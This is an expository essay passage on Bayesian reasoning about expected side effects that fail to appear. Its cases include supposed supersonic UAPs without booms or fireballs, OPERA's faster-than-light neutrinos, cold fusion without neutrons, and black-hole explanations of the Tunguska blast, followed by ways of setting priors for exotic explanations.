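For an object the size of a small van, Loeb and Kirkpatrick take an area of 10 square metres, a speed of 10 kilometres per second, and an air density of 0.3 kilograms per cubic metre, which is typical at a height of 10 kilometres. This gives a power of 1.5 terawatts. Data on meteors suggest that about a tenth of it comes out as visible light. That is 150 gigawatts, roughly the electrical output of 150 large nuclear reactors.

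The object's inferred width and speed v are both proportional to its assumed distance, so its area A grows with the square of that distance. The inferred power is proportional to Av³, so it grows with the fifth power of the distance. Assuming the filmed object is 4 kilometres away instead of 100 metres multiplies the distance by 40 and the inferred power by 40⁵, or about 100 million. Loeb and Kirkpatrick conclude that if a supposedly very fast object has no fireball, the assumed distance may be wrong.

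The missing light can also give a rough upper limit on the object's distance. Even after allowing for light spreading out as it travels, the predicted brightness at the camera grows with the cube of the assumed distance. If the camera could have picked up a glow a thousandth as bright as predicted and recorded none, the object was less than a tenth as far away as the observer assumed. The limit does not depend much on the fraction of power that becomes light. If that fraction were a hundredth instead of a tenth, the limit would roughly double.

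Very fast objects should also show up on radar, because they strip electrons from air molecules and free electrons reflect radio waves. Loeb and Kirkpatrick cite calculations for blunt craft that gave at least about 10 billion free electrons per cubic centimetre, enough to affect common radars. The electrons around the object and those trailing behind it both return an echo. A radar that times the echo also measures the distance to the object.

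The weak point is the meteor figure. The draft is wrong to state that any supersonic motion through the atmosphere would produce bright light. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound for decades without making the air around it glow. Air that meets an object moving at 400 metres per second warms by only about 80 °C. At 10 kilometres per second, each kilogram of air in the object's path receives 625 times as much energy, enough to break its molecules apart and make it glow. Meteors enter the atmosphere even faster, at more than 11 kilometres per second. They also vaporise, and the hot vapour adds to the light.

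If the filmed object were 4 kilometres away, it would be moving at about 400 metres per second. The missing fireball is almost no evidence against that speed and distance, because the camera would surely have recorded a fireball but a craft at that speed would not have produced one. The missing boom is much better evidence, because an ordinary craft at that speed does produce a shock wave.

### Why nobody might hear a boom

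The simplest explanation for the missing boom, that the object was not supersonic, is also the most probable after the update. But 0.05 is a low probability for hearing no boom if C is true, and an observer should check where and how the craft would have flown before using that figure.

Sound travels faster in warm air, and the air near the ground is usually warmer than the air above. A shock wave bends upwards as it descends into warmer air, and may never reach the ground. In still air, the boom from an aircraft in level flight reaches the ground only if the aircraft is moving faster than the speed of sound at ground level, about 340 metres per second at 15 °C. At a height of 11 kilometres, sound travels at about 295 metres per second, so an aircraft there can fly up to about 15% faster than sound without anybody below hearing a boom. Wind changes these limits.

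Refraction would not easily explain the silence in the example, because 400 metres per second is well above the speed of sound at the ground. It could if the true speed were 330 metres per second. The observer therefore needs to know how uncertain the speed is, as well as knowing that the best estimate is supersonic.

People hear a sonic boom only if they are within a strip of ground on either side of the flight path. The boom also arrives seconds after the aircraft has passed, so a witness may not connect the two. Military pilots do much of their supersonic flying over the sea or thinly populated ranges, so a fast conventional craft is often most probable where there are the fewest people to hear it.

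An aircraft's shape can also weaken the boom. NASA designed its experimental X-59, which has a very long, thin nose, so that shock waves from different parts of the aircraft don't merge and people on the ground should hear a soft thump. Such an aircraft could pass unnoticed, but there are very few of them, and they account for only a tiny part of the probability of C.

McGrew's three questions apply here with small changes. Would the boom have reached people on the ground? Would somebody have noticed and reported it? Would the observer have found the report? The table shows how the result depends on the overall chance that the observer would have learned of a boom if C were true. It assumes the same small rate of false reports under both explanations.

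| Chance of learning of a boom under C | N after the silence | C after the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 83% |
| 50% | 29% | 71% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 80% | 20% |
| 99% | 95% | 5% |

For the overall chance of learning of a boom to reach 95%, each of the three steps needs a probability of about 98%. That is plausible over a town on a calm day if the observer has asked around. An observer who puts each step at 80% gets only 51% overall, and the fast craft is still more probable, at about 71%. The silence makes the slow object more probable than the fast one only if the overall chance of learning of a boom is above 80%.

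Someone sure of the speed, and sure that people would have heard any boom, can still suppose that some unknown physics suppressed the shock wave. Loeb and Kirkpatrick consider only known forms of matter and standard physics, so they do not refute this. In an interview about the draft with the news site The Debrief, Loeb says that "the burden of proof is on those who claim new physics". In Bayesian terms, he gives new physics a low prior, which is reasonable because analysts often misjudge distances and nobody has ever measured a solid object moving through air at supersonic speed without a shock wave.

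### Accelerations of thousands of g

In *Estimating Flight Characteristics of Anomalous Unidentified Aerial Vehicles* (2019), Knuth, Powell and Reali draw a different conclusion from missing effects. Their most extreme case comes from November 2004, when the cruiser USS Princeton was training off southern California with the aircraft carrier Nimitz. Kevin Day, a senior radar operator on the Princeton, told them that objects had repeatedly dropped from 28,000 feet to sea level in 0.78 seconds.

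The researchers assumed that an object speeds up steadily for half the distance y and slows down steadily for the other half. If the descent takes time t, the acceleration is

a = 4y / t²

With y at 8,530 metres and t at 0.78 seconds, this gives about 5,700 g, where one g is the acceleration of a falling object near the Earth's surface. Allowing for a 10% uncertainty in the time and a smaller one in the height gives a most probable value of 5,370 g. The F-35 fighter's structure can withstand up to 13.5 g. The object's top speed would have been about 46,000 miles per hour, or 60 times the speed of sound. Even if it weighed only a tonne, accelerating it would have taken up to 1,100 gigawatts, and the energy involved would have equalled that released by about 100 tons of TNT.

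Knuth and colleagues acknowledge that such a release of energy should have been catastrophic for the surroundings, yet nobody reported a boom or great heat. They consider whether the observations are fabricated or seriously in error, or whether the objects use technology far beyond that of any known craft. They favour advanced technology in many of their cases because trained witnesses and several kinds of instrument were involved, and they take the missing boom and heat as a strong sign of unfamiliar technology or physics.

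The meteor figure is much more relevant here than it was for the filmed object, because 46,000 miles per hour (about 20 kilometres per second) is an ordinary speed for a meteor. Loeb and Kirkpatrick's formula gives 12 terawatts for an object of 10 square metres at that speed, even in the thin air at an altitude of 10 kilometres. If a tenth of that power became light, an observer 100 kilometres away would briefly have seen something about a hundredth as bright as the Sun. Any ordinary solid object making that descent would have been very hard to miss.

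The missing effects are therefore strong evidence against a solid object that obeys known physics and really fell that fast. But they do not favour unfamiliar physics over a mistaken speed. There would almost certainly be no boom or fireball to detect under either explanation. The Bayes factor between the two is therefore close to 1, and their relative odds depend on the priors and the other evidence. Similarly, Mrs Stewart's card scores ruled out chance but did not distinguish telepathy from deception.

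The researchers' best reply is that several kinds of observation agree. Agreement between independent instruments can be strong evidence, but in the Nimitz encounters the instruments did not measure the same manoeuvre. The 0.78-second time for the descent comes from a radar operator's account, and the researchers had no detailed radar data. A pilot, David Fravor, saw a white object disappear within about a second, from which the researchers estimate roughly 150 g. Another crew later filmed an object with an infrared camera, and the estimate from that video is about 76 g. The pilots' testimony and the video may support the claim that something was there, but they do not confirm a descent at 5,000 g.

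The 10% uncertainty in the time allows for an operator who slightly misjudged how long a real descent took, but not for a radar that joined echoes from two objects into one track, or a fault that produced a false target. If the descent took 7.8 seconds, the acceleration falls to 57 g, and if it took 78 seconds, to about half a g. Such an error would have to be large, but it would require no new physics. Scientific American's *Experts Weigh In on Pentagon UFO Report* describes how Mick West, a sceptical writer, has investigated whether flaws in newly deployed radar systems and familiar camera artefacts could explain some military incidents.

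The video estimate has a similar problem. It covers the moments when the object slides out of the picture and the targeting system loses its lock. If a camera has been turning to follow an object and stops, the object will slide out of view even if it isn't accelerating. Knuth and colleagues treat the camera as motionless because its displayed angles did not change. But the display shows only whole degrees, and the picture is just 0.7 degrees wide, so the camera could have turned by more than the picture's width without changing the reading. They also had to assume that the object was 40 feet long to convert its motion across the picture into metres.

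Knuth and colleagues add that their acceleration estimates, from encounters spanning more than 50 years, all fall within two orders of magnitude of one another, which they think makes exaggeration less likely. The formula can explain much of this agreement, because it gives thousands of g for any report that something covered several kilometres in about a second, whether or not the report is accurate. To favour unfamiliar physics over error, the researchers would need evidence that a real craft would leave and a mistake would not, such as a second radar's recording of the same descent.

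## Three claims tested by effects that should have occurred

In the sightings discussed so far, much of the doubt was about whether anybody would have heard the boom or recorded the fireball. Good instruments can make detection almost certain, and the strength of the evidence then depends on s, the probability that the claimed event would have produced the side effect. That probability was high for neutrinos that seemed to outrun light and for a black hole that supposedly struck Siberia. It was much harder to estimate for cold fusion, because the claimants said they had found a new kind of nuclear reaction.

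### Neutrinos that should have lost their energy

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. Neutrinos are very light particles that hardly interact with matter, so a beam of them from CERN, near Geneva, can pass through 730 kilometres of rock to OPERA's detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to cover that distance. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, which would make them 25 parts in a million faster than light.

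A week later Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, argued that such neutrinos would have lost energy as they travelled. An electrically charged particle emits Cherenkov radiation, the optical counterpart of a sonic boom, when it moves through water faster than light does. Neutrinos have no charge, but they interact through the weak nuclear force. This would allow a neutrino moving faster than light travels in a vacuum to lose energy by emitting an electron and a positron, the electron's antiparticle.

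Conservation of energy and momentum normally forbids this. Cohen and Glashow express the excess speed as

δ = (v² − c²) / c²

where v is the neutrino's speed and c is the speed of light. OPERA's claim gives a δ of 5 × 10⁻⁵. A neutrino with energy E and this excess speed has the same combination of energy and momentum as a particle with a mass equivalent to √δ × E. The beam's mean energy was 17.5 GeV (one GeV is roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass), so the effective mass was about 0.12 GeV. An electron and a positron together need only 0.001 GeV. The neutrino could therefore break up as a heavy particle does, and so could any other neutrino in the beam with an energy above about 0.14 GeV.

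The rate of emission grows with the fifth power of the neutrino's energy, and each emission removes about three quarters of that energy. Cohen and Glashow calculated that few neutrinos, if any, would reach Gran Sasso with more than 12.5 GeV. The neutrinos in OPERA's report had a higher average energy.

ICARUS, a detector filled with 760 tonnes of liquid argon, was in the same laboratory and received the same beam. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, including Cohen, used it to look for the pairs directly in *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos* (2011). They corrected a numerical factor in the original formulas and simulated each neutrino's journey instead of assuming that it lost energy smoothly. A 19 GeV neutrino would travel 490 kilometres on average before emitting a pair, so about a fifth of such neutrinos would arrive intact, and the sharp cut-off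 at 12.5 GeV disappears. A 30 GeV neutrino would emit pairs ten times as fast, and its chance of arriving intact would be below one in a million.

| | Observed | Expected at the speed of light | Expected at OPERA's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrino collisions that produced a muon | 308 | 315 | 98 |
| Those that deposited more than 25 GeV | 25 | 18 | fewer than 0.000001 |
| Electron–positron pairs | 0 | 0 | 7.4 million |

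Antonello and colleagues concluded from these results that δ was at least 2,000 times smaller than OPERA's value. If 7.4 million pairs were expected, the probability of seeing none by chance is e to the power of −7.4 million. Nobody should be that confident in a calculation in theoretical physics, so the strength of the evidence depends on how likely it was that the derivation applied.

The derivation required that energy and momentum be conserved in the usual way, that δ vary only slowly over the beam's range of energies, and that electrons be unable to travel faster than light. Earlier work had established that the top speed of electrons equals the speed of light to within one part in 10¹⁵. *Constraints on Neutrino Velocities Revisited* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2011) repeated the calculation by two methods and confirmed the formulas at relatively low energies, including OPERA's. *Constraining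 neutrino superluminality from searches for sterile neutrino decays* (2012) used data from an older CERN experiment, PS191, to set a strict limit on pair emission at energies of 1 to 8 GeV.

*Superluminal Neutrinos from Gauge Field* (2011) reports that by October three groups had already proposed theories that avoid the argument. One used the fact that the minimum energy a neutrino needs to emit a pair depends on how much faster neutrinos are than electrons. If both have the same top speed, that minimum is infinite, so no neutrino emits a pair.

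This seems to conflict with the measurements of electrons, but *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) points out that the relevant limits on electrons come from regions of extremely low density. So does the limit from a supernova seen in 1987, whose neutrinos exceeded the speed of light by at most two parts in a billion. A theory in which particles travel faster than light only inside dense matter, such as rock, would satisfy all these limits. But if the effect extended to the highest-energy neutrinos, all particles might need the same raised speed limit, which could conflict with the accepted account of how the first atomic nuclei formed.

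No pairs would be expected under either a theory of this kind or a timing error, so their absence could not show which explanation was right. Checks of OPERA's equipment showed that the cause was a timing error. The revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) traces the early arrival to a badly connected optical cable. An 8.3-kilometre fibre carried time signals from a GPS receiver to the detector's master clock. The bad connection let through less light, so the electronics at the far end took longer to register each pulse. As a result, the clock ran about 73 nanoseconds late and every neutrino's time stamp was too early. An oscillator that ran slightly fast shifted the time stamps the other way, which hid part of the error. After correction for both faults, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical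 uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

The faulty cable had its own side effect, which did appear. Some cosmic-ray muons travel almost horizontally through the mountain and cross OPERA and then a second detector, LVD, 160 metres away. The time difference between the two detectors jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians restored the connection. The jump of 73 ± 9 nanoseconds matches the delay in the fibre. The fault had therefore been present throughout the neutrino measurements. It had also affected a repeat of the experiment with shorter pulses in late 2011, which seemed to confirm the original result but relied on the same fibre. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reports timings of neutrinos from the same beam, with no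 sign that any had outrun light.

### Fusion without neutrons

In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, to force deuterium into a palladium rod. They reported more heat than the current or any chemical reaction could supply, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

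When two deuterium nuclei fuse in the ordinary way, they form helium-3 and a neutron about half the time, releasing 3.27 MeV (a thousand MeV make one GeV). The rest of the time they nearly always form tritium and a proton, releasing 4.03 MeV. The average is 3.65 MeV, or 5.85 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt is one joule per second, so one watt of heat requires

1 / (5.85 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second

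Half of these fusion reactions would produce a neutron, for a total of about 850 billion neutrons per second. Somebody standing a metre from an unshielded cell would have exceeded a radiation worker's annual limit in about ten seconds. The experimenters' good health was already evidence against ordinary fusion.

In their first paper, Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 neutrons per second, some 20 million times too few for one watt of fusion power. Richard Petrasso and colleagues at MIT cast doubt on even those neutrons by showing that a gamma-ray signal offered as evidence for them had the wrong shape. A team led by Michael Salamon then monitored cells in Pons's laboratory for several weeks and found no sign of fusion products.

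Fleischmann and Pons had noticed the shortage and proposed that an unknown nuclear process produced most of the heat. In the version that later became popular, two deuterium nuclei form helium-4 and pass the energy to the palladium as heat. Ordinary fusion also makes helium-4 about once in ten million reactions, but it then emits a powerful gamma ray, which nobody had detected either.

This reply requires three departures from known physics. The nuclei must overcome their electrical repulsion at room temperature, they must almost always form helium-4, which they normally almost never do, and the energy must reach the metal without energetic radiation. John Huizenga, who co-chaired the US government's 1989 review of cold fusion, called these departures miracles. The first has a partial precedent, because deuterium fuses at low temperature if a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, binds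 two nuclei closely together. But this fusion still produces neutrons about half the time, which suggests that low temperature alone does not prevent them.

The helium version also makes a prediction, but it is harder to test. Each reaction would release 23.8 MeV, so one watt of heat would be accompanied by about 260 billion helium atoms per second. A day's output would be less than a cubic millimetre of gas, about as much helium as there is in a sixth of a litre of air, so a small leak is a serious confounder. The chemist Melvin Miles and others reported in the 1990s that helium production correlated with excess heat, while critics suspected contamination from the air. Such contamination could not have explained neutrons at the rate expected from ordinary fusion.

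The heat itself has been hard to reproduce. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* describes experiments at SRI International in the 1990s in which Michael McKubre and colleagues detected excess heat only when they packed the palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold. That state is difficult to maintain, so a laboratory that finds no heat may not have created the required conditions.

Google later spent about $10 million on a new attempt, according to Pocketmags' *Google funds cold fusion research*. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reports that the programme, which involved several universities and a national laboratory, found no evidence of the effect. The researchers thought scepticism was justified but did not consider the case closed, because nobody had yet explored the relevant conditions thoroughly. University of Maryland's *Scientists revisit cold case cold fusion*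 describes the team as still looking for a reproducible experiment. The negative result counts against cold fusion, but how strongly depends on how close the team came to the conditions that proponents say are necessary.

The same group, led by the chemical engineer Curtis Berlinguette, has since published a positive result of a different kind. In a 2025 paper in Nature, the researchers fired fast deuterium ions into palladium and used electrochemistry to load more deuterium into the metal from the other side. The extra deuterium raised the rate of fusion by about 15%. The apparatus produced roughly a billionth of a watt of fusion power and consumed about 15 watts. Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, considers the team vindicated in its view that hydrogen inside palladium was worth studying. But this was ordinary fusion, driven by fast ions and measured by counting neutrons, so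 it does not support the idea of heat without neutrons.

### A black hole that should have come out again

On 30 June 1908 an explosion over the Tunguska river in Siberia flattened about 2,150 square kilometres of forest, but searchers never found an undisputed crater. The accepted explanation is that an asteroid 50 to 80 metres across blew up 10 to 14 kilometres above the ground (Felton, 2024, *Physicists Once Proposed The Tunguska Event Was Caused By A Black Hole*).

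In 1973 the physicists A. A. Jackson and Michael Ryan suggested instead that a black hole caused the Tunguska blast. In *Was the Tungus event due to a black hole* they gave it the mass of a large asteroid, between 10²⁰ and 10²² grams. A black hole of that mass would be no bigger than a virus, but its gravity would drive a shock wave through the air with roughly the energy of the blast. The black hole would then pass into the ground without leaving a crater or debris.

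Jackson and Ryan reasoned that the black hole would also have to leave the Earth, because it would have arrived faster than escape speed and lost only a small fraction of its energy on the way through. They predicted that it would emerge in the North Atlantic, between 40° and 50° north and 30° and 40° west, and would cause another shock wave in the air, one in the water, and a disturbance of the sea surface. They wrote that the exit "provides a check for the whole hypothesis". Ships' logs and oceanographic records were an obvious place to look for these effects, as Time's *A Black Hole in Siberia?* reported.

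The prediction that the object would exit the Earth was more certain than the prediction of where. Jackson and Ryan treated the path as nearly straight, which is reasonable for a very fast object. If the object had been moving only slightly faster than escape speed, the Earth's gravity would have bent its path and moved the exit by thousands of kilometres. But a blast like the one in Siberia would have been hard to miss anywhere in the Atlantic. Barographs in Britain recorded the pressure wave from Tunguska, more than 5,000 kilometres away, and the predicted exit was only about half that distance from them. *Detectable seismic consequences of the interaction of a primordial black hole* (Luo, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2012) notes that the lack of such traces was among the reasons scientists dismissed the theory in the 1970s.

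The black hole would also have shaken the whole planet, because its gravity would pull on the rock as it passed. Luo and colleagues simulated a hole of 10¹⁵ grams and found that it would release about as much seismic energy as a magnitude 4 earthquake. The size of the waves is proportional to the hole's mass, so their energy is proportional to the square of the mass. Jackson and Ryan's lightest hole was 100,000 times heavier, which implies ten billion times the energy, or a magnitude of more than 10. The largest earthquake on record, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5. Seismographs recorded only a modest tremor from Tunguska.

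There was also positive evidence for an ordinary object. *Tungus event revisited*, a 1974 reply to Jackson and Ryan, pointed to abnormally bright skies on the nights after the explosion and to small, nickel-rich magnetic globules in the soil. Unlike a bare black hole, a comet or asteroid would bring dust and metal with it.

The black hole explanation is hard to defend without evidence of an exit. Jenkoul (2004), in the online discussion *Tunguska black hole reconsidered*, rejects the idea that the hole evaporated inside the Earth. Stephen Hawking had estimated that such a hole would release about 10³⁰ ergs in its last tenth of a second, at least a million times the energy of the Tunguska blast. A hole of 10²⁰ grams would also be far from evaporating, since only holes lighter than about 10¹⁵ grams would have had time to do so since the Big Bang.

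*Tunguska Dark Matter Ball* (2014) replaces the black hole with a ball of dark matter about a centimetre across. The ball would strike at about 160 kilometres per second and stop a few thousand kilometres inside the Earth, so it would cause no exit shock. Hot material would then burst back up through tunnels and fell the trees. But the tunnels are another side effect, and geologists should still be able to find them.

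In 1965 Clyde Cowan, Chandra Atluri and Willard Libby proposed antimatter as the cause in *Possible Anti-Matter Content of the Tunguska Meteor of 1908*. Antimatter and ordinary matter destroy each other on contact, releasing so much energy that less than half a kilogram of antimatter could have powered a 20-megaton explosion. According to Time's *What Hit Siberia?*, they expected that the reaction would also have released vast numbers of neutrons. Many of these would have combined with nitrogen in the air to produce carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that trees absorb along with ordinary carbon.

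Moscow News' *What Was the Tunguska Meteor?* (1968) gives the predicted rise in atmospheric carbon-14 as 7%. Libby and his colleagues thought they had found an increase in the 1909 growth ring of a Californian oak. A group at Groningen University then examined the rings of a Norwegian tree and found no 7% rise, but did find signs that carbon-14 varied with the sunspot cycle, which could also explain a small increase in a single ring. One tree was a reasonable test because winds spread carbon dioxide around the hemisphere, so a large rise should have reached Norway as well as California.

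If antimatter supplied only a tenth of the explosion's energy, the expected rise would be only 0.7%, which is much easier to miss. But something else would then have to supply the other nine tenths, and the antimatter would no longer be needed. The proposal also had the older difficulty of explaining how antimatter could have travelled so far down through the atmosphere before it exploded.

### What the prediction rests on

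A hypothesis usually has several versions, and some of them may not produce the side effect. Let f be those versions' share of the hypothesis's probability. If detection is practically certain, the factor 1 − s × d, by which a missing effect multiplies the odds, is about f. Further searching cannot lower the odds much more, because the remaining versions don't predict the effect. Suppose a physicist had given 1% of the probability of faster-than-light neutrinos to theories in which such neutrinos emit no pairs. The ICARUS result should have cut the physicist's odds to a hundredth of their previous value, and the absence of another seven million pairs would hardly have lowered them further.

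A missing effect is therefore the strongest evidence against a hypothesis when the effect follows from general principles that every version of the hypothesis shares. The Tunguska black hole is the clearest case. Anything that heavy pulls on the rock around it, and anything that arrives faster than escape speed and barely slows down must leave again. To avoid both effects, a defender has to propose a different object. The neutrino argument was almost as firm, but it also assumed that electrons in rock obey the usual speed limit, which is false in a few theories. The production of carbon-14 was a firm prediction, but the amount depended on how much of the energy came from antimatter.

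A missing effect is weakest as evidence when one added assumption removes the reason to expect it, as with cold fusion. The absence of neutrons is overwhelming evidence against the claim that ordinary deuterium fusion produced watts of power, but hardly any evidence against "some unknown nuclear process", which never implied neutrons. The two claims need separate probabilities, and the second must start with a low one because it requires so many departures from known physics.

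The value of f must be the one that was reasonable before the search. Someone who gave the escaping versions 1% of the hypothesis's probability cannot transfer the other 99% to one of them after the search finds nothing. The hypothesis keeps only that 1%, plus any probability those versions gain because rival explanations also fail.

The same uncertainty affects the exotic craft (X) in the infrared film example, because nobody knows whether it would make a boom. If it were as likely to be heard as a conventional craft, the silence would lower its probability from 0.09% to about 0.02%. If it never made a sound, the silence would raise its probability to about 0.45% and lower that of the conventional craft. The observer cannot choose between these figures without a description of how the exotic craft moves through air.

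## Setting a prior for a vaguely described explanation

The prior probability of the exotic craft (X) is as doubtful as its likelihoods. The 0.0001 in the first table was only an illustration. An observer might defend a real figure by counting how past sightings turned out, multiplying the chances of everything X requires, judging how simple X is, or dividing the probability evenly among the possibilities.

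### Counting past cases

The Pentagon's newest figures are in AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, published in July 2026. It covers the reports AARO received between June 2024 and May 2025. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon investigating mysterious UAP event reported by the Navy near Virginia's coast* (2026) highlights the report's strangest entry, a Navy report of about 100 flying objects and two surface craft, which AARO is still investigating. The table compares the new figures with Brown's for the previous year.

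| Outcome | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Reports covered | 757 | 319 |
| Resolved, or recommended for closure | 292 | 117 |
| Archived for lack of data | 444 | 191 |
| Remainder | 21 | 11 |

Of the last 11 reports, AARO passed nine to specialists for further analysis. It probably merged the other two with reports about the same event. Every case it resolved had an ordinary cause, usually a balloon, bird, satellite, aircraft or drone, though one was a rocket launch and one was a person wearing a jet pack.

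Older investigations left fewer cases open. The U.S. Air Force's *Unidentified Flying Objects and Air Force Project Blue Book* lists 12,618 sightings between 1947 and 1969, of which 701 (5.6%) remained "unidentified". But those 701 cases are not comparable with AARO's archive, because Blue Book had a separate category for reports with too little information. GEIPAN, the UAP office of the French space agency, likewise puts cases with poor data in class C and keeps class D for those it cannot explain despite good data. Class D makes up only a few per cent of its files.

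Most open cases are in AARO's archive, which holds reports with too little data to tell whether the object did anything unusual. If nearly all reports have ordinary causes, about 60% of the ordinary objects that people report are archived. Even if every exotic craft were archived too, learning that a case was archived would multiply the odds of an exotic craft by only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The nine reports that went to specialists are less than 3% of the total, so belonging to that group could multiply the odds by up to 35 if every exotic craft would have reached it.

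Analysts can also find an ordinary explanation long after the event, once their methods improve. In the same year AARO resolved 370 cases, 256 of them from earlier years. It used a new method of three-dimensional modelling to identify 238 of the 370 as sunlight glinting off satellites. Only 114 of the resolved cases were new, so at least 124 of the 238 dated from an earlier year.

Civilian pilots had often estimated that such lights were at 45,000 to 60,000 feet. Satellites orbit hundreds of kilometres up, so the pilots were wrong by a factor of ten or more. This matters for the filmed object because the probability that a slow object would look supersonic (0.01 in the table) depends on how often people misjudge distances that badly.

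Lane (2025) argues in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis* that the explained cases don't count against the alien explanation at all. He imagines somebody drawing balls from a bin while clouds pass overhead. About 95% of the balls are visibly white, and the rest are drawn when it is too dark to see their colour. If the clouds come at random, the unseen balls are probably white as well. But sightings may not go unexplained at random, because whether a sighting can be explained may depend on what the object was. Investigators can recognise a balloon, but nobody knows what an alien craft looks like, so any alien craft would stay among the unexplained cases. An investigating office could therefore identify thousands of balloons and no alien craft even if a few of its cases involved alien craft.

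That is a good objection to the simplest use of base rates, but Lane goes too far when he says that we can learn nothing about the rest from the explained cases. The observer needs them to estimate how often ordinary objects produce reports that seem strange at first, and so to judge the ordinary explanations. Investigators could also look for open cases that resemble his random clouds, such as a recording lost to a disk failure, where the loss had nothing to do with what was recorded. If such cases turn out to be ordinary whenever a copy surfaces, the other open cases that lack data for similar reasons are probably ordinary too.

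Past cases can therefore be used to set rough priors for the slow nearby object (N) and the fast conventional craft (C). They don't provide a prior for X, although a long run of cases with ordinary causes limits how common a new kind of cause can be.

### Multiplying the steps

If there are no past cases to count, an observer can break a hypothesis into steps and estimate each one. In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson did this for the hypothesis that aliens are behind the UFO cases that are hardest to explain. He gave each of these steps a probability of at least 10%, on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

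1. Life reached the Earth from elsewhere while the Sun was still in the cluster of stars where it formed.
2. The same life reached a sister star and produced a long-lived, advanced civilisation there long before now.
3. That civilisation stopped itself from spreading across the Galaxy, wanted to stop others from doing so, and travelled here long ago to wait for us.
4. While it waits, it causes or allows encounters like those people report, and neither hides completely nor announces itself.

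Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Hanson regards this as a minimum because he thinks most of the steps are more probable than 10%. The third step is meant to explain why astronomers don't see a sky full of alien engineering.

Hanson's figure happens to equal the table's prior for X, but his is the probability that aliens are behind the hardest cases at all, while X is the hypothesis that an exotic craft flew past one particular camera. Suppose the probability that aliens are here is 1 in 10,000 and that, if they are, they account for one in a thousand objects of this kind. The prior for X is then 1 in 10 million, and the supersonic reading raises it only to about one in a million. Even someone certain that aliens visit the Earth and account for one such object in a thousand would give X a probability of less than 1% after seeing the speed.

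The product is also very sensitive to the estimates. If each of the four steps had a probability of 30%, the product would be nearly 1%, and if each had 1%, it would be one in 100 million. Evidence from biology and astronomy doesn't yet constrain the probabilities of the first two steps to within a factor of ten, and there is hardly any evidence about the last two.

Hanson compares his prior with those in criminal trials. The chance that one given person will try to kill another given person in a given hour is less than one in a trillion, yet juries convict on testimony. The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because juries already know that murders happen. Also, as in Price's lottery, a mistaken witness could have accused any of a great many people at any time, so a false accusation of this person for this hour is itself extremely improbable, whereas false reports of strange craft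 mostly fit the same few descriptions.

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. Ćirković (2022), in *Alien technology, conjunction and ergodicity*, thinks that people who discuss alien artefacts tend to forget this. He asks whether it is more probable that the interstellar object 'Oumuamua is an alien artefact, or that it is an alien artefact and a solar sail, a thin sheet that sunlight pushes along. The second cannot be more probable, because every alien solar sail is an alien artefact. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge the more detailed story more probable when the extra detail fits their mental picture, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Ćirković emailed his question to about a dozen astrobiologists and reports that they did even worse than Tversky and Kahneman's subjects, though he calls the poll completely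 unofficial.

Anybody who finds an alien solar sail more probable than an alien artefact of some kind commits the conjunction fallacy, but that is no reason to avoid specific proposals. "An alien artefact" predicts almost nothing about how an object will move, whereas a physicist can calculate how sunlight would push a sail of a given thickness. A specific version has a lower prior, but its likelihood can be calculated. Hanson does not commit the fallacy, because he uses his detailed story only to set a minimum prior for the broader hypothesis.

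Ćirković also argues against the idea that modest alien technology is more probable than advanced technology because any civilisation that can build the advanced kind can also build the modest kind. By that reasoning, an alien observing Earth should expect to see more war chariots than jet aircraft. New technologies usually replace old ones, and most civilisations would probably be much older than ours, so he concludes that a solar sail is a surprisingly primitive thing to find. The chariot example shows that what a civilisation could build is a poor guide to what an observer will see, although a very old civilisation might use simple devices for purposes nobody here has thought of.

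Some people argue that nobody can justify being more than 99.99% sure that there are no aliens near the Earth. Such confidence would need a strong reason to think that advanced life is extraordinarily rare, that interstellar travel is impossible, or that visitors would be obvious. Each of these claims has some force, but slow robotic probes seem physically possible, and aliens who wanted to study life on Earth might prefer not to disturb it. On this view, a probability above 1 in 1,000 that aliens are nearby is reasonable even if every UFO report is a mistake.

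This may be right about aliens, but it does little to support them as an explanation for UFOs. A motive for secrecy makes it easier to believe that aliens are here unseen, which is Hanson's third step, but it makes his fourth step harder to believe, because aliens with better reasons to hide are less likely to be filmed. An observer therefore cannot use the probability of well-hidden aliens as the prior for a visible object in an infrared film.

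### Measuring simplicity

Other things being equal, people tend to prefer the simpler explanation. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a formula, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain and defend. His universal prior gives a hypothesis H the weight

2^(−K(H))

where K(H) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that generates H's predictions. Each extra bit halves the weight, which is also what happens to the chance of producing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. No valid program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding one. Every hypothesis that a computer could express gets some weight, however small.

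A factor of 10,000 corresponds to about 13 bits, less than two characters of ordinary text. A program that described the world in any detail would be far longer, so its weight would be too small to be informative by itself. The observer has to compare the weights of different programs, and the comparison depends on the difference in their lengths.

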